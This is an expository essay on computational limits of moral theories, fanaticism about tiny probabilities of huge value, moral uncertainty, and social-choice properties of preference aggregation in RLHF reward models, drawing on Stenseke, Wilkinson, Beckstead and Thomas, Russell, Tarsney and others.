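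### Rules and virtues

A rule such as "in this situation, do that" takes almost no time to follow if the right action for every situation is already stored in memory. But 60 yes-or-no features distinguish 2⁶⁰ situations, so storing an action for each would take a huge amount of memory, and somebody would still have to work out which actions to store.

Stenseke considers several versions of the Golden Rule, "treat others as you would like them to treat you". In the simplest, an agent compares each action with her own preferences. With ten actions and 20 preferences, that takes 200 checks, but this version forbids a judge to imprison anyone if she wouldn't want to go to prison herself. A better version uses the preferences of everyone affected. For the same ten actions and 1,000 people with 20 preferences each, it takes 200,000 checks, which a computer can do quickly, but the judge would have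 to know all those preferences.

Other theories look for rules that self-interested people would have reason to keep. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each person, where nobody gains by changing only their own. Every finite game has at least one, but finding the one with the highest total payoff is NP-hard. Finding an equilibrium is easier if people can coordinate through a shared signal, as drivers do with traffic lights. A computer can then find one in polynomial time, but finding the best one is still NP-hard for many kinds of large games.

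Reasoning about duties is also computationally hard. For many logics based on possible worlds, deciding whether a formula always holds is PSPACE-complete, and the main decision problems of input/output logic are NP-hard or co-NP-hard. Stenseke mentions one tractable deontic logic, but it can express very little.

Virtue ethics, which is about good character, may seem to avoid calculation, since a brave person often acts without deliberating. But people have to learn to be brave. Stenseke treats this as learning from examples. Suppose a learner considers |H| possible rules for telling brave acts from others, and one of them is correct. To be at least 1 − δ sure of finding a rule that is wrong in at most a fraction ε of cases, it is enough to see this many random examples:

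n = (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ)

Suppose acts differ in 30 yes-or-no features, and ε and δ are both 5%. If an act is brave whenever it has certain features and lacks certain others, there are 3³⁰ possible rules, and 720 examples are enough. If any pattern could be right, the formula gives about 15 billion examples, although there are only about one billion kinds of act. A learner therefore has to assume in advance that bravery follows a fairly simple pattern, and someone has to justify that assumption. Even with enough examples, finding a rule that fits them can be NP-hard.

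### Saving effort

Stenseke and Balkenius measured how much work a program saves by turning its conclusions into rules. They had three programs make 300 decisions each in ten simulated situations. Every action had a value between −40 and 40, which a program could learn only by trying the action. A thorough program tried all the actions and then compared their values again at every decision. A quick program repeated the first action it found with a positive value. A rule-making program explored like the thorough one, but stored the best action for each situation as a rule.

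The thorough and rule-making programs both ended up choosing the best actions, while the quick one chose worse ones. The rule-making program used one-twentieth of the thorough program's resources. This saving was almost inevitable, because each situation came up about 30 times on average and never changed, so looking up an old answer always took fewer resources than working it out again. If the situations had changed, the rules would have gone out of date without the program detecting it. The program also learned which actions were harmful by performing them, which nobody would allow with real patients.

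Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, study a more general trade-off between breadth and depth. Breadth, b, is the number of people or groups that an agent distinguishes plus the number of influences between them. Depth, H, is how many steps ahead the agent looks. In their simplest model, an agent with a budget B must satisfy:

αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B

The constants α, β and p determine how much computation a given breadth and depth require. If all three are 1 and the budget is 1,000, an agent with a breadth of 100 can look nine steps ahead, but one with a breadth of 500 can look only one step ahead.

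In one example, a platform wants to reduce polarization among five users: two extremists, two moderates and a "connector". It can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well, and sanctions cause resentment that fades slowly. If the platform looks two steps ahead, sanctioning all three scores better than sanctioning the extremists alone (−0.088 against −0.297). If it looks ten steps ahead, sanctioning all three scores worse (−0.715 against −0.581), and the gap is even wider in the long run. A platform that puts the extremists and the connector in one category makes the mistake of sanctioning all three however far ahead it looks, because it cannot sanction the extremists alone.

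Kanwal and colleagues describe moral theories as ways of allocating limited computation. Utilitarians use it to consider more people, while contractualists, who ask whether an act can be justified to each person, use it to look further ahead for fewer people. Virtuous agents rely on what they have learned instead of looking ahead. On this account, people with the same values may disagree because they allocate their computation differently.

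This may explain some disagreements, but it can't explain all of them. Suppose one option gives three people welfare of 10, 10 and 1, and another gives them 5, 5 and 2. The first has the higher total and the second is better for the worst-off person, so utilitarians and contractualists (as the paper models them) would disagree even with unlimited computing power. The framework also measures every theory by how closely it approximates a discounted sum of welfare, a standard a Kantian would reject. The simple formula for the computation required also leaves out the search among possible plans, which grows exponentially in Stenseke's problems.

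### Does intractability make a theory false?

A critic of consequentialism might argue that nobody is obliged to perform the best action, because nobody can work out what it is and people are obliged to do only what they can do. The usual reply comes from R. Eugene Bales, who in 1971 distinguished an account of what makes actions right from a procedure for making decisions. Consequentialism may be correct about what makes an action right even if calculating consequences is a bad way to choose one.

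The critic still has to show that "can" requires knowing how, and intractability doesn't establish that. If one of a million combinations opens a safe, you are physically able to dial it even though you don't know which it is. Similarly, the coordinator may be able to carry out the best plan without being able to identify it.

The argument would also refute too many other theories, because finding the best rules for self-interested people is intractable, and so is learning a virtue that might follow any pattern. It would not refute a theory that consists of a short list of forbidden acts, but being easy to check is no evidence that the list forbids the right acts.

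Complexity results also mostly describe the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard, no known method solves every instance quickly, but many instances may still be easy. The solver that Tang and Lin used on Arrow's theorem took less than a second, although the general problem is NP-complete. Conversely, a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps for n actions counts as tractable, but it would need more than 10³⁰ steps for only two actions.

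Settling for a good enough plan often makes the computation easier, but not always. Stenseke describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where any child left alone may get into mischief. In the general form of this problem, even deciding whether the best plan achieves anything is PSPACE-hard, which rules out an efficient method that always gets reasonably close to the best.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. If P ≠ NP, he is right that no ordinary computer can find the best action efficiently in every case. But a machine that can't do this could still make better decisions than people usually do.

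The more serious objection is that a theory nobody can follow gives no guidance. Stenseke proposes that a theory meant to guide agents should only require them to solve problems that are tractable with the resources they have. Bales's distinction doesn't answer this objection, because the coordinator still needs a way to decide. Choosing the decision procedure with the best consequences requires another consequentialist calculation, perhaps a harder one. Defining the right action as the one with the highest expected value doesn't help either, since calculating expected value generally requires the probabilities that are hard to compute.

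She doesn't need the best procedure, however. She could compare two evacuation rules using records of past floods and adopt the one that saved more lives. Consequentialism would still guide her, since it determines what she counts, even though she never computes a best action. This works for floods because they recur and their results soon become clear. It helps much less with decisions whose main effects are centuries away, and the objection has considerable force in those cases.

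### The argument from the halting problem

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) argues that the halting problem prevents machines that learn their moral principles from data from being moral agents. He imagines a military drone that must destroy military targets, minimize collateral damage and respect international law. It is about to strike an airbase when civilians gather nearby, and it will carry on with the strike unless it reaches a new decision. He argues from Turing's theorem that no "Moral Checking Machine" is guaranteed to determine whether the drone will reach one, so the drone might kill the civilians only because it was still calculating. Passamonti thinks a moral agent must be able to decide in every situation, and concludes that the drone isn't one.

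Turing proved that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop, but we can still tell for some programs. For example, a program that compares ten options and picks the best one will stop. Passamonti says his argument covers neural networks too, but a network with a fixed number of layers also stops, because it performs a limited number of operations on each input. He is right that people can't easily read the principles such a network has learned. This makes its decisions hard to predict but doesn't affect whether it stops.

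The drone's designers could also add a timer that aborts the strike if the drone hasn't decided within two seconds. The drone would then always do something definite, though sometimes the wrong thing. The danger in the example comes from making the strike the default.

Passamonti assumes that a human operator would always reach a decision. But people sometimes freeze under pressure, and nobody can guarantee that a particular person will decide in every situation. If moral agency required such a guarantee, humans wouldn't qualify either.

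No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever do something forbidden. If we add a forbidden act to the end of a harmless program, the new program performs that act only if the original one stops, so a perfect test for forbidden acts would solve the halting problem. Engineers can work around this by restricting the most dangerous steps to programs simple enough to verify. For example, the drone's weapon could stay locked unless a short program that they have proved correct releases it.

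## Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Even an agent that could compute every expected value instantly might be wrong to act on the results. Suppose one programme saves a thousand lives for certain. Another has a one-in-a-trillion chance (10⁻¹²) of saving 10¹⁶ lives and otherwise achieves nothing. The second saves 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁶ = 10,000 lives in expectation, ten times as many as the first. But anyone who chooses it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people the first programme would have saved will die.

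Numbers this large come up when philosophers consider the distant future. Nick Bostrom estimated in 2003 that the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, could contain 10²³ people. If that many people will live provided humanity survives, lowering the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁸ is worth 100,000 lives in expectation. Donors face a real choice between spending money on preventing malaria and spending it on slightly reducing the risk of a global catastrophe.

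### How expected value leads to fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines fanaticism as the view that, for any sure good, however great, and any probability above zero, however small, there is a finite prize so large that having that probability of getting it is better than the sure good.

Fanaticism follows from maximizing expected value if value has no upper limit. A probability p of a prize worth V has a higher expected value than a certain v whenever V is greater than v/p. So a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of saving more than 10¹⁰³ lives is better than saving a thousand lives for certain. The total view of populations sets no limit on value, and neither does the average view if there is no limit to how long and good a life can be.

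Most people find fanaticism absurd. Wilkinson replies that people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one experiment, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk, and in another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results give us some reason to distrust our reaction to a one-in-a-trillion chance. But people often still reject the gamble when they understand exactly how small the chance is and how large the prize is.

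### Fifty thousand good trades

Rejecting expected value isn't enough to solve the problem. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of winning it by 0.1%:

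| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²² |

Each trade looks excellent, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night.

The argument works with other numbers and other goods. Start with any sure good, and take any theory that ranks gambles:

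1. Suppose that a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight cut in its probability.
2. Then there is a chain of gambles, each better than the one before, that lowers the probability from 1 to any chosen level above zero in a finite number of steps.
3. By transitivity, the last gamble is better than the sure good.

A theory must therefore have at least one of these features:

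- Recklessness: for any sure good and any probability above zero, that probability of some finite prize is better than the sure good. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- Timidity: however strictly we define "slight", there is a slight cut in the probability of some prize that no finite increase in the prize can make up for.
- Non-transitivity: "better" isn't transitive when it is applied to gambles.

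Many people at first like every trade the devil offers but prefer the first ticket to the last, so their preferences are non-transitive. Weakening transitivity to acyclicity avoids the mere addition paradox, but it doesn't help here because these preferences form a cycle. Beckstead and Thomas therefore concentrate on the choice between recklessness and timidity.

The same trilemma arises for suffering. A theory that is timid about suffering sometimes implies that a slightly lower chance of misery is worth any increase in the years of misery, however large. Beckstead and Thomas find this even harder to accept than timidity about happiness, because additional years of misery don't seem to become less bad.

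### Multiplying the stakes

Wilkinson's arguments for fanaticism count against timid theories. One relies on scale independence, the principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when every value in both is multiplied by the same positive number.

Suppose Nora thinks that a one-in-a-million chance of saving lives is never better than saving a thousand for certain, however many lives are at stake. What should she think about smaller sure goods? There are two possibilities:

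- For some smaller sure good, a one-in-a-million chance of enough lives is better. Perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten million people is better than saving one person for certain. Multiplying everything by a thousand, a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten billion should then be better than saving a thousand for certain. Nora denies this, so she violates scale independence.
- A one-in-a-million chance is never better than any sure good, however small. Then somewhere between one in a million and certainty, there are two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one. Otherwise a chain like the devil's would lead from certainty down to one in a million. Nora might have to say that a 30% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives is no better than a 30.0000001% chance of giving one person a pleasant minute.

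The first position is easier to defend than the second, which is very hard to believe. Wilkinson accepts that scale can matter for money or apples, since your hundredth apple is worth less to you than your first. He denies that it can matter for moral value, because on the total view each extra life adds as much as the last. This argument is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks that extra lives matter less and less in risky choices, because they already reject its reasoning.

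### Lives in distant galaxies

Another argument for fanaticism is harder to resist. It uses two principles:

- Stochastic dominance: one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level.
- Separability: lives that our choice can't affect make no difference to which option is better.

*Tiny probabilities of great value*, a guide on a website about utilitarianism, explains the argument with a distant planet. Suppose you can create one happy life for certain or take a 28% chance of creating four. You can't affect the planet, and you don't know how many happy lives it contains:

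| Probability | 28% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky option | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Safe option plus planet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Risky option plus planet | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With either option, the total is between one and four lives. If you take the risk, a total of four has a probability of 28%, and the other three totals have 24% each. If you play safe, a total of one has a probability of 28%, and the other three have 24% each. The risky option is therefore better by stochastic dominance when we include the planet. By separability, it must also be better when we leave the planet out.

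The same construction works for any probability above zero, not just 28%. For a one-in-a-million chance, it works if the prize is 1,000,001 lives and the planet has a suitable range of possible populations. Counting in thousands of lives extends the result to a sure thousand, and larger units extend it to larger sure gains. Fanaticism therefore follows without using expected value.

Oddly, the planet in this example is empty exactly when your gamble pays off. Wilkinson avoids this by using a result of Christian Tarsney's, in which the background uncertainty is independent of the gamble but makes extremely good and extremely bad totals fairly likely. In Wilkinson's version, the uncertainty is about the ancient civilisation of the Indus Valley, which archaeologists know less about than ancient Egypt. For someone who rejects fanaticism, the risky option can then be better overall. Yet she knows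 that after years of research she would no longer think it better, whatever she learned about the Indus Valley. Wilkinson considers this deeply irrational.

### The St Petersburg game

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that the principles behind these arguments cause trouble of their own. His proofs use the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes one toss, the game creates 2 happy lives. If it takes two tosses, it creates 4, and each further toss doubles the number. The expected number of lives is infinite:

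½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Let N be the number of lives the game creates. Two more games depend on both N and the toss of a separate penny. Game X creates 1 life if the penny lands heads and 2N − 1 if it lands tails. Game Y does the reverse.

1. X has a ½ chance of 1 life, a ¼ chance of 3, a ⅛ chance of 7, and so on. Each prize is one life less than in the St Petersburg game, so the St Petersburg game is better by stochastic dominance. It is better than Y for the same reason.
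2. Suppose one game takes place here and another in a distant galaxy. By separability, two St Petersburg games are better than X here and Y there.
3. But X and Y together always create 1 + (2N − 1) = 2N lives. Two St Petersburg games that depend on the same tosses also create 2N, so neither pair can be better.

Separability therefore conflicts with stochastic dominance if all that matters is the number of happy lives. Strictly speaking, the argument about the distant planet survives, because it needs separability only for gambles with finitely many outcomes. Russell doubts that there is a good reason to accept separability for those gambles but not in general. That seems too pessimistic, since many rules that hold for finite sums fail for infinite ones, and mathematicians still use them for finite sums. But his result shows that our intuitions about distant lives aren't completely reliable.

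Fanaticism also implies that some gambles are better than all their possible outcomes. For any good x₀, there is a prize x₁ such that a ½ chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for certain, then a prize x₂ such that a ¼ chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. A gamble with a ½ chance of x₁, a ¼ chance of x₂, a ⅛ chance of x₃, and so on without end is at least as good as the ¼ chance of x₂ alone, which is better than x₁. It is also at least as good as the ⅛ chance of x₃ alone, which is better than x₂. The same reasoning applies to each later prize, so the gamble is better than every prize it offers. Russell and Yoaav Isaacs call such gambles improper.

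Suppose a fanatic has a ticket for one improper gamble, and a second, independent gamble has slightly worse prizes. She prefers her own ticket before the draw. But with some sets of prizes, she will wish she had the other ticket after the draw, whatever she wins. Wilkinson found this kind of inconsistency irrational in the Indus Valley case. Russell proves that a general principle against it, combined with stochastic dominance, rules out fanaticism. Wilkinson's argument relies on the same principle, so it can't establish fanaticism.

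A weaker principle, which covers only questions with finitely many possible answers, is compatible with fanaticism, and with some further assumptions it implies fanaticism about either goods or harms. Russell finds every consistent position strange and doesn't choose between them.

Infinite prizes make matters worse for fanatics. If a tiny chance of some huge finite prize is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better too. In Wilkinson's example, $2,000 can save one person from malaria or fund research that might, in the distant future, make infinitely many happy lives possible. A fanatic has to fund the research unless the chance of success is exactly zero. Beckstead and Thomas point out that fanatics would have bizarre reasons even for sensible choices. Their main reason not to smoke, for example, might be the hope of surviving until someone discovers how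 to give them an infinitely good life.

### Putting a limit on utility

The standard way to avoid fanaticism is to maximize the expected value of a utility that has an upper limit. For example, n happy lives might have utility n / (n + 10¹⁰), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. A thousand lives for certain then have a utility of about 10⁻⁷, while a 10⁻¹² chance of 10¹⁶ lives has an expected utility of at most 10⁻¹², so the certain option ranks much higher.

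This result depends on how many other lives there are. Suppose distant galaxies already contain 10²⁰ happy lives. A thousand more add about 10⁻²⁷ to the total utility, while the gamble adds about 10⁻²⁶ in expectation, so the gamble is now ten times as good. An extra 10¹⁶ lives are only a ten-thousandth of the existing total, and the utility curve is almost straight over that range, so the calculation is nearly the same as ordinary expected value. An agent with this utility function would have to estimate the population of other galaxies before deciding whether to save a thousand people here.

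Some formulas avoid this dependence. Russell describes one in which n happy lives have utility −2⁻ⁿ, which rises towards zero as n grows. Adding a known number of distant lives multiplies every utility by the same positive amount, so the ranking of options stays the same. But if bad lives count as negative numbers, a million of them have a utility of −2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and utility has no lower limit. An agent that uses this formula is fanatical about suffering, since it would accept any certain loss to avoid a tiny risk of a large enough one.

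A limit also leads to extreme caution when no probabilities are small. Beckstead and Thomas compare two options that depend on a coin toss. The first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ happy years bring you close enough to the limit, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years.

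### Ignoring small probabilities

Another approach is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714. Bradley Monton has revived the idea, arguing that maximizing expected value gives good results only in the long run, and we live only once. A person who took a one-in-a-trillion gamble every second for 80 years would have about a 0.25% chance of ever winning. Wilkinson replies that this matters less in ethics, where many people make such choices and the world benefits no matter who wins.

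The simplest version of the rule, which ignores every outcome whose probability is below a threshold, doesn't work. Suppose a vaccine will save anywhere from 1 to 10,000,000 people, with every number equally likely. Each number then has a probability of one in ten million. If the threshold is one in a million, the rule ignores every possible outcome, even though the vaccine is certain to save someone.

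Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, tail discounting, which ignores the best and worst extremes of each gamble except to break ties. It has no difficulty with the vaccine, but it treats probabilities on either side of the threshold very differently. Under this rule, a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives that falls just below the threshold is no better than a very slightly higher chance, just above the threshold, of creating one. The rule is also as reckless as before just above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a big enough prize is still better than any sure good.

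In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) adds that most real decisions involve small differences between moderate probabilities. A vote might raise a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 50.00001%. Tail discounting gives full weight to such a difference, so it can recommend the same long shots as ordinary expected value.

Someone who dislikes fanaticism might therefore want a broader rule, on which a sure improvement is always better than a small enough shift in probability. Tarsney proves that this leads to a circle. For a simple illustration, suppose that one in three counts as a small probability and that three states of the world are equally likely:

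| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After step 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After step 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After step 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each step adds one unit in every state but takes four away in one of them. Someone who ignores one-in-three chances accepts all three steps and ends up with 3 for certain instead of 4. The same happens with a million states to someone who ignores one-in-a-million chances, if the loss at each step is large enough. Anyone who avoids fanaticism in every case must therefore give up acyclicity, unless some outcome is too good to improve or a better outcome for certain isn't always preferable.

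### Leaving long shots unranked

In earlier work that Russell and Wilkinson both discuss, Tarsney proposed that stochastic dominance is the only requirement on choices between gambles. Saving a thousand people for certain gives a better chance of saving at least one person, but the 10⁻¹² gamble gives a better chance of saving at least 10¹⁶. Neither option dominates the other, so an agent may choose either.

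This avoids both fanaticism and its opposite, but it also leaves much easier choices unsettled. Neither saving one person for certain nor taking a 99.9% chance of saving a million dominates the other, so the two are unranked when considered alone, although nearly everyone would take the gamble.

Uncertainty about the rest of the universe makes the requirement stronger. As in the example of the distant planet, a risky option can dominate a safe one once we add lives that neither option affects. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that our actual uncertainty about life on other planets is wide enough for this to happen in many choices where the chance of success is at least one in a billion, and probably in some where it is much lower. The proposal then supports many ordinary judgements, but it also requires some of the long shots it had seemed to make optional. It also violates separability,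 because what we should do here depends on our uncertainty about other planets.

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney recommends a flexible attitude to the choices that remain open. An agent can begin with no preference between a long shot and a sure thing, then treat each choice as a commitment. In the example with three states, she could accept the first two steps but would refuse the third, because it would leave her with something worse than she started with. She avoids the circle, but what she should do depends on what she happened to choose earlier.

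### When an unlikely moral theory takes over

An agent can also become fanatical because she is unsure which moral theory is true. Suppose a foundation can pay for clinics that will save a thousand people, or for research with a one-in-a-million chance of making 10¹⁶ future lives possible. Its director has 99.99% confidence in a theory on which only people alive today matter. She has 0.01% confidence in a version of the total view. If she weights each theory's valuation by her confidence in it, she gets:

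| | Present people only | Total view | Weighted value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinics | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Research | 0 | 10¹⁰ | 1,000,000 |

Although she is almost sure that the research is worthless, its expected value is a thousand times that of the alternative. The research would still have the higher expected value if her confidence in the total view were only one in a million.

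The table assumes that a life saved today has the same value on both theories. Critics often object that different theories have no common scale, but Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem arises without one. They apply Harsanyi's theorem with theories in place of people. If the director and all the theories rank options by expected utility, and she follows any ranking they all share, her utility must be a weighted sum of theirs, with every weight positive. Such a sum is normally unbounded if any part of it is, however small that part's weight, so she will be fanatical about a good if any theory she takes seriously is.

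An exception arises when theories disagree about whether something is good. If the director has some confidence in a theory on which future lives are bad, that theory could cancel out the total view. But her decision would then depend on which of two tiny degrees of confidence was larger, and she probably couldn't tell.

One remedy is to act on the theory you find most credible. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have defended this rule, under which the director should build the clinics. But the result depends on how we count theories. If she had 40% confidence in the total view and 20% in each of three theories that restrict concern to present people, she would have to follow the total view even though she thought it was probably false. Brian Weatherson and others deny that our confidence in moral theories affects what we should do. That prevents an unlikely theory from outweighing the others,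 but it doesn't help the director decide when she is uncertain.

She could also rescale each theory so that its best available option gets 1 and its worst gets 0. The clinics then win by 0.9999 to 0.0001, but the result now depends on options that nobody would choose. Suppose she has 60% confidence in the present-people theory and 40% in the total view, so that the clinics win by 0.6 to 0.4. Adding a harmful third option, worth −9,000 on the first theory and 5,000 on the second, raises the research from 0 to 0.9 on the first theory's new scale. The research's overall score becomes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94, and it beats the clinics.

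Another remedy treats the theories as parties to a negotiation. If the director can divide her budget, and each project's value is proportional to what she spends on it, one standard bargaining rule gives each theory a share equal to her confidence in it. The clinics get 99.99% of the money, and increasing the stakes on the total view a billionfold doesn't change the split. But the bargain can depend on what would happen if the theories failed to agree, and somebody must specify that. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt found this approach somewhat less prone to fanaticism than weighting values by confidence, but they tentatively concluded that weighting was still better.

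## Aggregation in AI systems trained on human preferences

Companies that build chatbots have to combine the opinions of many people, who often disagree about which answers are good, much as the foundation's director had to combine several moral theories. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the company trains its language model to give answers like the ones they preferred. This procedure works as a voting rule and has some of the faults that social choice theorists have found in other voting rules.

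### From comparisons to a score

An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The company uses many such choices to train a reward model, a program that gives each response y a score r(y). Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which y beats z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ). Responses with equal rewards each win half the time, and a response with a lead of 1 wins 73% of the time. Training looks for the rewards that make the annotators' choices most probable, which means minimizing

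Loss = Σ log(1 + e^(r(loser) − r(winner)))

where the sum runs over all comparisons. The company then trains the language model to give responses with high rewards without moving too far from its original behaviour.

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise around a shared scale of quality. If annotators really want different things, training still produces rewards, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain what those rewards represent. Suppose the company has unlimited data, compares every pair equally often and can give each response any reward. The rewards then rank responses by the Borda rule, that is, by how often each one wins on average against the others:

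1. Raising r(y) slightly changes the loss in proportion to y's predicted win rate minus its actual win rate.
2. At the minimum this change is zero, so every response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one.
3. The predicted average is an increasing function of the reward. If we count each response as tying with itself, it is the same function for all of them, so a higher reward always goes with a higher Borda score.

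The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum at finite rewards. This fails if one response wins every comparison, because raising that response's reward always lowers the loss.

### Losing the vote and winning the training

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
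| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B gets the highest reward. If we set B's reward to 0, minimizing the loss gives A about −0.31 and C about −1.55. The reward model therefore predicts that A is preferred to B 42% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. No three rewards fit all the percentages, so training matches each option's average win rate but gets the individual comparisons wrong.

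Training the language model can magnify a small gap like this one. In the ideal case, training multiplies each response's original probability by e^(s × reward) and rescales the results, where s measures how strongly the company optimizes for reward. With s = 10, B's small lead in reward multiplies its probability relative to A's by more than 20.

This isn't obviously a bad result. Everyone ranks B first or second, while 40% rank A last. B also gives more total welfare if the majority's preference for A over B is less than two-thirds as strong as the minority's preference for B over A. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable responses, and that critics think this gives bland ones an advantage.

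When preparing the data, many developers replace the annotators' choices on each pair of responses with the majority's choice, which can reverse the outcome. The rewards then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote, and A comes first.

### Adding a paraphrase

If we remove C, A beats B by 60% to 40% and gets the higher reward. C is nobody's favourite, but including it changes which of the other two gets the higher reward, which violates Arrow's independence condition.

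C might be a clumsier wording of B, since everyone ranks it directly below B. Adding C gives B an opponent it always beats, which is enough for B to overtake A. Adding copies of B can also make it lose. Suppose instead that C is a different answer, and we add three paraphrases of B that people can't tell from the original. Each version of B now wins 40% of the time against A, 100% against C and 50% against the other three versions, for an average of 0.58. A still averages 0.6, so it wins.

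This matters because language models produce many versions of the same answer, and how many of them annotators see depends partly on chance in sampling. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed weighting each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate. The four versions of B then share roughly the weight of one response, and B wins, as it did before the copying.

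Their guarantee assumes that preferences change only gradually as responses change, so it doesn't cover the clumsy wording that everyone rejects in favour of B. If A has half the total weight and B and C share the other half, B still beats A. The method also requires someone to decide how to measure the distance between responses, and therefore which ones count as the same.

### Rejecting what everyone prefers

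A practical reward model calculates rewards from features of the text so that it can score responses nobody has compared. This means it can't choose each response's reward separately. Luise Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model that adds up weighted features can give response y a lower reward than response z even if every annotator prefers y, whereas the Borda rule never ranks y below z in that case.

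*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with an example that needs only one annotator. In a numerical version, responses are scored on friendliness and accuracy: a scores (1, 0), b scores (0, 0) and c scores (−0.01, 0.01). The annotator values accuracy twice as much as friendliness, so she prefers a to c and c to b. If the size of the model's weights is limited, training puts almost all the weight on friendliness, because that best fits her preference for a over the other two. The model then ranks b above c, even though she prefers c. With several annotators, this can occur without an explicit limit, because large weights would make the model confidently wrong about comparisons on which people disagree.

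Hollender and Kraiczy analyze systems trained on written principles by treating each principle as a voter. A response could be more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another and still get a lower reward. This can happen even with more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. But these are constructed cases, and they don't show that large reward models often fail this way.

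Training can provably restore unanimity for linear rewards if the differences between the compared options' feature vectors are spread evenly across all directions and have equal length, so that no feature dominates. Even then, the learned rewards can contradict a consistent majority ranking.

### How common are cycles?

A majority can prefer response A to B, another majority B to C, and a third C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, and rewards can't reproduce it because they are numbers. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, assuming no ties, rewards can match every majority preference if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. With three responses, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. With at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle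 approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

The theorem assumes that annotators draw their rankings independently at random. In the simplest version, all rankings are equally likely. In the more general version, each response has a weight, and annotators fill their lists from the top, choosing each remaining response with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within fixed bounds, so no response can be overwhelmingly better than the rest.

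Adding annotators can make cycles rarer, although *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes this theorem as a result about growing numbers of annotators. If every response has a different weight, any annotator is more likely than not to prefer the heavier of two responses. With a fixed set of responses and enough annotators, the majority will almost certainly prefer the heavier response in every pair, so there will be no cycles. Many of the cycles in the theorem therefore come from asking a few annotators about many responses.

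The number of preference cycles that training must handle also depends on which responses the reward model can distinguish. If two responses have identical features, the model cannot detect a cycle that depends on the difference between them. Dong and colleagues tested this on joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot answers. As they added features, the model lost less information, but more of the remaining error came from preferences that no single score could fit. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

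Bradley–Terry training can contradict a majority preference even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. In the example with A, B and C, there is no cycle and some rewards agree with every majority, but training produces different ones.

### Where Arrow's theorem fits

Arrow's theorem applies only indirectly to RLHF, although several papers on RLHF cite it as a proof that no method can combine people's preferences fairly. With unlimited data and a reward model that can assign any reward to each response, RLHF always produces a transitive ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator. This is consistent with the theorem because RLHF violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that how it ranks two responses can depend on people's preferences about other responses.

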